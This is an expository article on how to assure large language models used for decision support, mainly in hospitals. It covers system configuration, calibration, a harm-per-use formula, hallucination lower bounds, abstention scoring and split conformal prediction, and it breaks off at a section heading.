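# Assurance of large language models used for decision support

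## What has to be assured: the model, the system around it and the person who decides

A large language model (LLM) is a program that extracts statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Clinicians, lawyers, analysts and officials now use LLMs for decision support, in which a system informs or recommends while a person makes the decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, similarly says in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that such software may "enhance, inform and/or influence" a clinician's decision without replacing or directing the clinician's judgement. According to the American Medical Association, the share of physicians using AI in practice rose from 38% in 2023 to 81% in 2026, though *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI*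 (Yost, Callas and colleagues, 2026) points out that the figure includes tools for paperwork and scheduling.

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence and argument, that a system meets a stated claim in a stated setting. A hospital might claim that, when its ward doctors ask about blood thinners, its assistant gives the recommendation in the current guideline at least 98 times in 100. A test on several hundred past questions would be evidence. The argument would be the reasons for believing that those questions resemble the ones doctors will ask next month, and that the version tested is the version on the wards. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, consider the argument the weak point for systems that act through tools, because test results can satisfy every procedural requirement and still fail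 to support a conclusion about the system in service. Engineers call the written version of this reasoning an assurance case, and the international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), also uses claims, evidence and argument. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), assurance can be carried out by the developer, the organisation that deploys the tool or an outside firm.

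A claim of this kind covers much more than a model, as the path of a single query makes plain.

### One query through a hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant that answers questions from its clinical guidelines. A ward doctor asks whether a patient on a blood thinner should switch to another drug now that their kidneys are working less well. Four parties affect what happens next: the model provider, which trains the model; the integrator, which builds the assistant around it; the hospital, which supplies the records and guidelines and decides who may use the tool; and the doctor.

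The integrator's software puts the doctor's question into a prompt, the full text that goes into the model. The prompt follows a set protocol: fixed instructions, then extracts from the patient's record, then the question. The extracts may lack the latest blood test, or the software may cut a long record short because it exceeds the amount of text the model can take in. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* reports that limits of this sort, or a failure to answer at all, caused problems in nine of 31 studies of infectious-disease use. The instructions also matter. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) found on real diagnostic cases that the role a designer assigns to the model can influence both its output and the resulting decision. The integrator controls the protocol, the hospital controls the record, and the doctor chooses the wording of the question.

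The next step is retrieval, in which the software searches the hospital's guideline library and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. The library may still hold last year's edition, which is the hospital's responsibility, or the search may return the passage on patients awaiting surgery instead of the one on kidney disease, which is the integrator's. Even if the model summarises the wrong passage perfectly, the advice will be wrong. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, a test on German neurovascular guidelines, reports that one small model answered 20.0% of questions correctly without the guideline text and 57.6% with it. Failure to retrieve the relevant text was the main reason for wrong answers.

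The advice in this case depends on a figure for kidney function, so the model sends a calculator the patient's age, weight and blood creatinine (a waste product that the kidneys clear). If it sends last month's creatinine, or the right value in the wrong unit, the result will be wrong even though the calculator works correctly. If the calculator does not respond, the model may write a plausible figure anyway. The integrator configures these connections and the hospital supplies the live data. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) works through this division of labour for a hospital negotiating to buy a chatbot for its doctors. It suggests, among other things, that the hospital require the chatbot to indicate clearly when it is running without its specialised medical model. Changes to other software can also cause failures. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation,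 & Prevention* (2025) sketches a scenario in which one supplier changes its dictation software, the text in the patient records shifts, and another supplier's sepsis-warning tool fails, with nobody well placed to find the cause.

The model then writes its answer one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every candidate, and the decoding settings determine how the software picks among them. At a low "temperature" the software nearly always picks the most probable candidate. Raising the temperature makes it pick less probable ones more often, so two doctors who ask the same question may get different advice. Integrators usually choose these settings, but the provider controls the model and may change it. Yost and colleagues warn that vendors update commercial models without announcing it, and cite a study in which a widely used model's accuracy on a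 simple task fell from 84% to 51% within four months.

Finally, the doctor reads a paragraph recommending a switch, perhaps with a link to the guideline passage. The doctor may open the link, compare it with the chart and notice that the creatinine result is a month old. A busy doctor may change the prescription without checking. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or other evidence should overrule it. The decision is formally the doctor's, but the integrator's screen design and the workload set by the hospital can affect whether the doctor checks the advice.

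Responsibility and knowledge are therefore split between different parties. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025) observes that clinicians are often accountable for a final decision that several parties have shaped. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that software providers have in some settings shifted risk management onto end users, who may have no practical control over the risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that users understand best how they will use the tool. But they may not know about failures that someone further up the chain has identified, and no single party has a complete picture.

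### Why a score for the bare model does not settle the matter

Assurance has to cover a configuration in its operating conditions. The configuration is the exact model version, prompt protocol, retrieval source, tools, decoding settings and interface in use. The operating conditions are the users, cases, data and workload in practice.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express the behaviour of a deployed system as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the scaffolding (prompt, memory, retrieval, tools and interface) and C is the context (users, tasks and oversight). They imagine two clinical tools built on the same model. The first passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the reply. The second makes the model ask about history, current medication and allergies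 before it answers. The tools behave differently, but no test of the model alone can distinguish them because they share it. A model's test score applies to a deployed tool only if S and C are the same as in the test or make no difference to the result.

The components around a model often affect how well the system performs, and they can make it better or worse. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes a planning test in which GPT-4, an early model by today's standards, produced valid plans for 40 of 100 problems. When a separate program checked each plan and returned the invalid ones for revision, the number of valid plans rose to 88. The model's score alone would badly underrate this system, and the combined score would overrate the model in any system without the checker.

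A system can get worse even when its model has not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traced complaints about the company's coding products to three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and an added instruction to keep replies short. None of them altered the model, and performance did not decline for programs that connected to it directly. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the instruction about length, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic had a large engineering staff monitoring these tools, and hospitals will rarely have as many people checking a prompt.

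The model itself still matters. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* compared the same base models with and without access to a surgical guideline. Retrieval cut the share of answers with invented content from 42% to 4%, but the gain in accuracy came mostly from the weaker models and was small or uncertain for the strong ones. Vishwarupe and colleagues also still accept model tests as evidence about models. A poor score on relevant questions is a good reason to stop early, but the rest of the configuration still needs to be examined after a high score.

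One practical objection is that a hospital would have to repeat its tests endlessly if every edit to a prompt created a new configuration. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes a workable answer for robots that also applies here. The assurance claim should name the versions, tools, tasks and operating domain it covers, and list in advance the changes that require fresh validation. This works less well when nobody knows about a change, as with silent updates by a vendor or assistants that keep a memory between sessions. Richard and colleagues note that such assistants can differ from one week to the next without any declared change. Much published research is also hard to use because it doesn't identify the configuration tested. Yost and colleagues cite an analysis of radiology studies in which only 21.5% gave the model version and date of access, and 17.2% gave the settings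 that govern randomness.

### Reliable, calibrated and checkable

Three properties make up most of what a hospital would want to claim, and the first is reliability. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, adopts an international definition in which a reliable item performs as required, without failure, for a given time and "under given conditions". The conditions matter because an assistant may be reliable for common questions in office hours and unreliable for rare conditions or for notes that a tired doctor typed at night. NIST asks for test sets that represent the expected use, and Samani and Atkeson likewise point out that an estimate of reliability holds only for inputs like those in the test.

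A tool is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, about nine in ten are correct. Calibration is distinct from both accuracy and the ability to rank cases. Yost and colleagues describe a bladder-cancer model that ranked patients well by risk, but whose predicted survival times were too inaccurate to give to any patient.

Calibrated confidence scores help a doctor decide which answers to check, provided the scores vary from case to case. Suppose a tool gives 10,000 answers, marking 1,000 as 60% certain and 9,000 as 99% certain, and both figures are accurate. The first group contains 400 errors and the second 90, so a doctor who checks only the first group, a tenth of the total, could find up to 400 of the 490 errors. If the tool instead marked every answer as 95% certain and was right 95% of the time, it would still be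 calibrated, but the doctor could not use the scores to choose which answers to check.

An output is checkable if a person or program can test it against a source, a calculation or a rule before acting on it. In the blood-thinner example, a checkable answer would show the guideline passage with its edition, the creatinine value with its date, and the calculation. US law exempts certain decision-support software from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet that condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. An answer that can be checked in a clinic may therefore be impractical to check in a resuscitation room. Test designers have paid little attention to whether outputs are checkable. Vishwarupe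 and colleagues examined 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and found none that scored whether an output helps its user to verify it.

### The trouble with fluent errors

An LLM produces false statements by the same process as true ones, and in the same even, professional prose. A plausible but false or unsupported statement produced by a model is usually called a hallucination. Older software tends to fail visibly, with a blank field, an error code or an impossible number, and a junior colleague who is out of their depth hesitates or says so. Unless someone has built a usable measure of confidence into the LLM system, the wording gives readers no sign of an error and no reason to check again.

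Nias, Aryal and colleagues, in *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, had people rate 240 model responses to decision problems, several of them about ships at sea. On a five-point scale, the responses averaged above the midpoint for plausibility and for offering clear actions, but 2.43 for showing their assumptions, sources or reasoning. The raters agreed only weakly, so the exact averages deserve little weight. They disagreed more about how well a response showed these grounds than about whether it seemed plausible, and the grounds are what a careful doctor would need to judge.

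Without a signal of which answers are likely to be wrong, a doctor who wants to catch errors has to check answers roughly at random. This takes about 20 checks for each error found if the tool is right 95% of the time, and about 50 if it is right 98% of the time. Each check takes as long as before and nearly always confirms the answer, so a sensible person under time pressure will do fewer of them. Improving a model can therefore weaken the checking that the rest of the system depends on. Experiments with users are needed to find out how much this happens in practice.

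### Harm per use

A simple product brings these considerations together:

**harm per use = P(wrong) × P(acted on, given wrong) × cost**

The expected harm from wrong advice is the product of three factors: the probability that the advice is wrong, the probability that the user follows wrong advice instead of catching it, and the average damage when that happens. Greater reliability lowers the first factor. Informative confidence estimates and outputs that the user can check lower the second.

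Two hypothetical assistants each answer 10,000 questions. The first is right 95% of the time, and its users catch 80% of its errors. They miss 100 of its 500 wrong answers, so 1% of its answers lead to bad decisions. The second is right 98% of the time, but it writes so smoothly and cites so little that its users catch only 20% of its errors. They miss 160 of its 200 wrong answers, so 1.6% of its answers lead to bad decisions. If the errors are equally serious, the second assistant does more harm, and a buyer who compared only accuracy would choose the worse tool. The second assistant's users would have to catch half of its errors to reduce the bad decisions to 100.

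Adding an automatic checker does not remove the second factor, because the checker misses errors too. In the planning test that Samani and Atkeson discuss, when GPT-4 replaced the separate program as the judge of its own plans, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones. A judge like this, used as a safeguard in a hospital, would stop about one error in six.

The harm an error causes varies more than the other two factors. In *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models*, Devanand, Verghese and colleagues (2026) sort intensive-care tasks by how badly an error could harm the patient and whether it could be undone. They put guideline interpretation in the middle tier and drug dosing in the top one, where they advise against routine use of the models. The tiers rest on the consensus of six authors and have not yet been tested clinically, but the reasoning holds up well. The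 blood-thinner question begins as guideline interpretation and becomes a dosing question when the doctor asks how much to give. Suppose that of every 100 errors that doctors act on, 98 cause one unit of harm each and two cause 100 units each. Those two account for 200 of the 298 units of harm, about two-thirds, but would hardly affect average accuracy over all questions.

The formula leaves out the harm from good advice that a doctor rejects and the time spent checking. It also can't show by itself whether an assistant helps, since doctors make mistakes without one too, and a fair comparison needs their unaided error rate on the same cases. The factors are not independent either. If users catch the absurd errors and miss the subtle ones, the relevant harm is that of the errors that get through, which may be higher or lower than the average over all errors. The formula is still useful for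 sorting evidence, because hardly any single study measures all three factors. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, advises basing trust on results from one's own workload instead of a benchmark ranking, and the table shows roughly which results bear on which factor.

| Kind of evidence | Part of the harm formula it can inform |
|---|---|
| Mathematical results | P(wrong): how low it can go, and what a method can guarantee on similar cases |
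| Benchmark tests | P(wrong) on a fixed set of questions, and calibration |
| Experiments that change one part of the system | How P(wrong) moves with the prompt, retrieval or settings |
| Audits of outputs against sources | P(wrong) by type of error, with some indication of cost |
| Experiments with users | P(acted on, given wrong) |
| Field trials | The product of all three, in one place and period |
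| Records from deployed systems | Cost, and errors that earlier tests missed; rates only where someone also counts the uses |

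## Mathematical results: why models guess, and what can be guaranteed

Two mathematical results bear on the probability that an answer is wrong, which is the first factor of the harm formula. The first is a lower limit on the error rate of a model that has only learned to imitate text. The same research offers a reason why later training often leaves the model guessing, even though it could remove those errors. The second result is split conformal prediction, a method that uses past cases with known answers to keep the error rate on new cases of the same kind below a chosen level, on average.

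### From writing text to judging it

Developers train an LLM in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model that predicts the next word. Post-training then adjusts the base model to follow instructions and make fewer false statements. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the errors of base models. Three of its four authors have worked at OpenAI. Their earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), explains some steps of the proof more fully.

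The authors assumed that the training text contained no falsehoods, to rule out that obvious source of error. They then showed that a base model that does badly at judging whether a given text is valid must also do badly at writing valid text.

Suppose a finite collection of plausible texts consists of |V| valid texts and |E| false ones, each containing at least one falsehood. A base model gives every text a probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the false ones.

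Now imagine a quiz in which each question shows a text and asks whether it is valid. Half the questions use texts from the same source as the training data, all of them valid. The other half use false texts, picked with equal chances. Anyone who can see the model's probabilities can use them to take the quiz, by answering "valid" if the model gives the text a probability above 1/|E| and "false" otherwise. Let m be the share of questions that this method gets wrong. Then:

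**err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ**

The last term, δ (delta), is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts the method labels "valid" and their total probability in the source of the training data.

The proof treats the two kinds of quiz mistake separately. If the method labels a false text "valid", the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. The quiz shows the text with probability 1/(2|E|), so the model generates it more than twice as often as the quiz shows it. If the method labels a valid text "false", the model gives that text a probability of at most 1/|E|, and all such texts together receive at most |V|/|E|. When δ is small, however, the model gives the texts at or below the 1/|E| cut-off about as much total probability as the data source does. Any of this probability that does not go to valid texts must go to false ones.

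For example, suppose the collection consists of 365 statements, each giving a different birthday for the same person. The model has no information about which is right, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the method labels all of them "false". It is wrong only about the true statement, which makes up half the quiz, so m is 1/2. No text is labelled "valid", so δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.73%.

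Kalai and colleagues describe δ as a weak measure of calibration. It concerns the probabilities a model gives to whole texts, not the confidence an assistant states to a doctor. They expect δ to be small after pretraining because training rewards better predictions. If a model gave the texts above the cut-off too much total probability, scaling it down would improve the model's predictions. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but it imitates the training text very badly, and its δ is so large that the bound drops to zero or below.

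### Facts that appear only once

The bound is most informative for facts that follow no pattern. Spelling follows rules that a model can extract from examples, whereas knowing a million birthdays is no help with the next one. For facts of this kind Kalai and colleagues replaced the quiz with a quantity that someone could count in the training data. A question is a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. With at least 99% probability:

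**err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ**

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The authors summarize the result as follows: if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. That figure is approximate because it leaves out the correction terms. With 100 million training examples and δ at zero, the lower bound is about 18%. With one million examples, it is below 8%, because the third term alone subtracts almost 12 percentage points.

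The theorem uses the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, to estimate how many facts are missing from it. This estimator goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a fifth of the birthdays mentioned in a pile of obituaries belong to people who come up only once. About a fifth of the next batch will then probably concern people who have not come up at all. The errors in the theorem fall on these missing people, since a model can memorise a birthday that it saw once. The paper also describes a procedure that memorises every fact in the text and picks at random for the rest. Its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, so the theorem's lower bound on errors could not be raised much.

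The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that training cannot depend on answers missing from the training text. Those answers can therefore be treated as if they were drawn at random after training, so no training procedure can do better than chance on them. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not help, because the bound already allows for them.

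For decision support, this gives a rough guide to which answers to distrust when a model works from memory. A widely used guideline's main recommendation appears in many documents, as national capitals do, and base models rarely get capitals wrong. A dose adjustment reported in one case study, or a minor procedural ruling by a local court, is much more like a birthday. But models can also get facts wrong that are mentioned often. Kalai and colleagues point out that publications usually appear in several places, such as web pages and CVs, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. They suggest that the way models store information may be the cause.

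The paper's simplest example of a poor model predicts each word from the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model will be wrong at least half the time on this pair, however much text it has seen. Modern LLMs have a similar problem with counting letters, because they process text in chunks of several letters.

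Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. Using an older version of the theory (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), they examined how much probability a model gives to statements absent from its training data, which they called innovation. A model that hallucinates must innovate, and one that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate. More data alone does not remove the problem if the model keeps producing new statements. Their proof assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic. For example, a kidney-function estimate for a new patient may be absent from the training data and still follow correctly from a formula.

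### What the lower bound leaves open

The theorem does not show that hallucination is unavoidable, although news reports have sometimes presented it that way. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a program that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, and the bound does not constrain it because it fails to imitate ordinary text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. Vempala (2025), one of the preprint's four authors, adds in a talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

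A hospital assistant differs from a base model in all these respects. Its model has had post-training, and it can look up the guideline, call a calculator, and be instructed to decline. The theorem therefore doesn't give the assistant's error rate on questions about blood thinners. It also doesn't identify which answers are wrong, and it counts a misspelt name and a fatal dose as equal errors. It assumes that users' questions have the same distribution as those in the training text, although the authors expect more errors when the distributions differ.

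Retrieval can supply facts that a model lacks, but the model may still have to respond without them. If the lookup of a patient's latest blood test fails, the model has no more basis for stating the result than for stating a stranger's birthday. Whether it invents a number or says that the result is missing depends largely on what post-training has rewarded.

### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

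Most tests of LLMs give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p if it answers and zero if it declines, so answering gives a higher expected score whenever p is above zero. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365.

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and hardly ever declined. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%. Its accuracy was therefore lower in the ordinary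 test because it declined more questions.

Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, while the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers use such scores to choose between training methods and between versions of a model, so they may well select for guessing. This inference is plausible but less certain than the arithmetic, because the researchers did not compare models trained under different scoring rules, and developers also use private tests whose rules may differ.

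### Penalties and stated thresholds

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer lose L points. The expected score from answering is

**p − L(1 − p)**

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence threshold t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

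**L = t/(1 − t)**

A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, 0.75 needs 3 (the preprint misprints this as 2), and 0.9 needs 9. With a penalty of 9, an answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 1.8, or −1, so declining is better. One that is 95% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.45, or +0.5.

The threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does relative to the good a right one does, both compared with answering "I don't know". If a hospital judges that a wrong answer about a dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, its threshold should be 0.9. An assistant that drafts search terms for a librarian could use a much lower one. Kalai and colleagues make a similar comparison between an invented acronym and a wrong figure for a lift's capacity.

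Examiners have penalised wrong answers for decades. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A test with a hidden penalty can only favour one fixed level of caution, whereas a stated penalty lets the same model guess when asked for its best guess and hold back when errors are heavily penalised. Testers can check whether it does so by varying the stated penalty.

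For their case study, they queried four leading models in February 2026 with default settings. They tried a simple safeguard in which each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system replied "I don't know". In the table, the first four columns show results from ordinary prompts with no scoring rule, and the error rates there follow from the published scores. The last two columns show the average score when the prompt stated a penalty of 1 for errors.

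| Model | Right, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard | Score under stated penalty, no safeguard | Score under stated penalty, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

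The safeguard removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. It raised every model's score under the stated penalty. It also helped when the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, but for that test the researchers had changed the safeguard to pick the better of the two answers, so the comparison tests a different procedure.

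The models were not cautious enough at higher stakes. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question. They did decline to answer more often as the threshold rose, with one exception. The study is good evidence that a scoring rule can change which safeguard looks best, but it involved no training, so it can't show that models developed under open rubrics would hallucinate less.

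Stating a threshold may also have less effect than it seems to. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of abstentions from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Abstention depended on the wording of the prompt and hardly at all on the number. Even when Moon's prompts stated the probability that an answer was right, the number had little effect on whether the models gave that answer.

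Larger models appear to respond more to the stated threshold, though imperfectly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained more as the threshold rose, but it gave its own confidence too little weight. A rise of one percentage point in confidence offset a rise of only about two-thirds of a point in the threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent scoring rule, notes that the rule creates an incentive but does not give the model an accurate estimate of p.

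An alternative is to let a separate program decide whether to release the model's answer. Moon asked each model, in a fresh chat, whether its answer was correct, and used questions with known answers to turn the response into a probability. The program then released only answers whose probability was above the threshold. It released 46% of answers at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, and the released answers were right 71%, 82% and 89% of the time. Unlike the models, the program did what the threshold required. But it depended on suitable examples, and could do worse than never answering when Moon set it up with one collection of questions and used it on another.

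### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction also applies a threshold outside the model, and it comes with a proof. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) sets out the steps. Suppose the hospital's assistant has to choose between five options for a patient on a blood thinner. The hospital first collects n past cases that were not used to train the model and in which experts have agreed on the right option. It then chooses a score for how badly an option fits a case according to the model, such as 1 minus the probability the model gives that option. The hospital calculates this score for the right option in every past case and sorts the results from smallest to largest.

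Next it picks an acceptable error rate, α (alpha). The threshold q is the k-th smallest score, where

**k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up**

For a new patient, the assistant shows every option whose score is no higher than q. The probability that this set contains the right option, which statisticians call coverage, is at least 1 − α. If no two scores are equal, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

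With 99 past cases and an error rate of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the assistant shows every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. If the probabilities for a new patient are 0.70, 0.20, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the doctor sees two options. If they are 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, the doctor sees three, and the longer list is a sign that the case is harder.

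The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) formally defines this as meaning that reordering the cases does not change their joint probabilities. Cases picked at random from the same population meet this condition. Their scores then meet it too, so the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 scores. It therefore has a 90 in 100 chance of being among the 90 smallest. If it is, it is no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99, so the right option is in the set. The same argument works for other values of n and α, except that rounding up may add a little coverage.

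The proof does not depend on how good the model is. Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, but the sets then become too large to be useful. A hospital that received four of the five options for nearly every patient would still have its 90% coverage but would learn very little. The number of past cases also limits what a hospital can claim. If k is larger than n, the method has no finite threshold and must show every option. An error rate of 10% therefore needs at least 9 past cases, 1% at least 99, and 0.1% at least 999.

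The exchangeability assumption can fail without a hospital noticing, because no calculation on the old cases can reveal the failure. It may fail if the vendor updates the model, the guideline changes, or the tool moves from the wards to the emergency department. Experiments have found coverage below its target after changes of setting.

### Deleting doubtful claims from free text

Most assistants write paragraphs, and nobody can list and score every possible paragraph. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, found a way around this that later researchers have built on. They noticed that making an answer less specific has the same effect as adding options to a set, because a vaguer answer is compatible with more versions of the truth. If a model is unsure which farm Abraham Lincoln was born on, it can answer "Kentucky", which is correct whichever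 farm in the state it was.

In practice, the researchers made answers less specific by deleting claims. GPT-4 wrote an answer and then split it into claims, which *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) describes as self-contained statements that someone can verify independently. To score each claim, they had GPT-4 answer the same question five more times and counted how many of the new answers included it. They removed claims that scored below a threshold, and GPT-4 combined the remaining claims into a new answer.

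The threshold comes from the conformal formula. For each past question, a person marks every claim as true or false and finds the lowest safe cut-off, meaning the lowest one where no false claim survives at that cut-off or any higher one. Suppose an answer has four claims with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the third is false. The cut-off has to be above 3, so the true claim with a score of 1 is removed too. The researchers then sort the safe cut-offs for all the past questions and take the k-th smallest, as before. By the same ranking argument, a new answer will contain no false claims with probability at least 1 − α.

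Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on 50 questions from each of three collections. On short biographies, where GPT-4 did worst, the share of answers with no false claim rose from about 30% to 80%, and about half the claims remained. That share rose from 78% to 93% on questions people had typed into Google, and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems. The samples were small, and the result had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across repeated random splits of the data. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the threshold formula does not depend on the model, so developers can apply it to a current one.

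The guarantee covers only the truth of the claims that remain. An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. Deleting a true claim can also do harm. If the original advice is to switch drugs unless the patient is about to have surgery, and the exception gets a low score, the doctor may see only the advice to switch. Whether the shortened advice then counts as false depends on how the hospital's experts marked such cases during calibration. Mohri and Hashimoto did the marking themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier work by paid online workers. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) allows a second model to check claims against a reference text, which is cheaper. The guarantee then covers what the second model accepts, so that model's mistakes affect it.

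Claims that depend on each other are a further problem. If the method deletes the second step of a calculation and keeps the third, the reader can't follow the reasoning. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a solution that maps which claims depend on which and keeps only connected groups, but notes that an accurate map may not be available in practice. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) steers the model towards confident text from the start instead of deleting claims afterwards. It reports more useful answers at the same target for factual accuracy, especially where claims are strongly connected.

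### An average over cases, not a promise to a patient

A tool with 95% coverage is right for 95% of patients overall. A doctor may wrongly take this to mean that the advice for a particular patient is 95% likely to be right. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient how much a drug will lower their blood pressure, with 95% coverage. The statements could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for everyone else. If the under-25s make up 5% of patients, the statements would have to be right for all the others.

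A guarantee for each patient would be better, but no useful method can give one without further assumptions about the population. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that any method with such a guarantee must produce ranges of infinite average width when patients differ on a continuous measure. For nearly every patient, such a method would tell a doctor nothing useful about how their blood pressure might change. This is because hardly any two patients share the same age, history and test results, so past cases cannot rule out that a particular patient is an exception.

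One compromise is to require 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, however the groups are defined. A hospital can achieve this by aiming for 99.5% coverage overall. Errors then affect at most 0.5% of all patients, so even if they all fell in one group containing a tenth of patients, they would affect only 5% of its members. But the ranges or sets become much larger, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better.

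A hospital can get guarantees for particular groups of patients if it names the groups in advance. For instance, it can calibrate separately for patients with poor kidney function, and the ranking argument then holds within that group. Each group needs enough cases, so a hospital that wants a 1% error rate for a rare condition has to find at least 99 past patients with it. The same applies to a law firm that wants separate guarantees for tax and immigration questions.

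Groups defined by the output need particular care because the user can see which group a case belongs to. Suppose 80 of every 100 patients get a single option and the other 20 get several. If the longer lists always contain the right option and the single options are right 70 times out of 80, coverage is 90% overall. Among patients with a single option it is 87.5%, and the doctor has least reason to hesitate in these cases.

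The guarantee is an average over possible sets of past cases as well as over future cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats coverage for one particular calibration set separately. A hospital calibrates once and keeps the resulting threshold, which may be a little too low or too high. For a target of 90%, the standard deviation of its long-run coverage is about three percentage points with 99 past cases and about one with 999.

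The basic method counts all errors equally, so it leaves out the last factor of the harm formula, the severity of a mistake. Angelopoulos and Bates describe an extension called risk control, which limits the average harm from errors instead of their number. To use it, the hospital needs clinicians to assign a number to the severity of each kind of mistake.

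## Benchmark tests of knowledge and stated confidence

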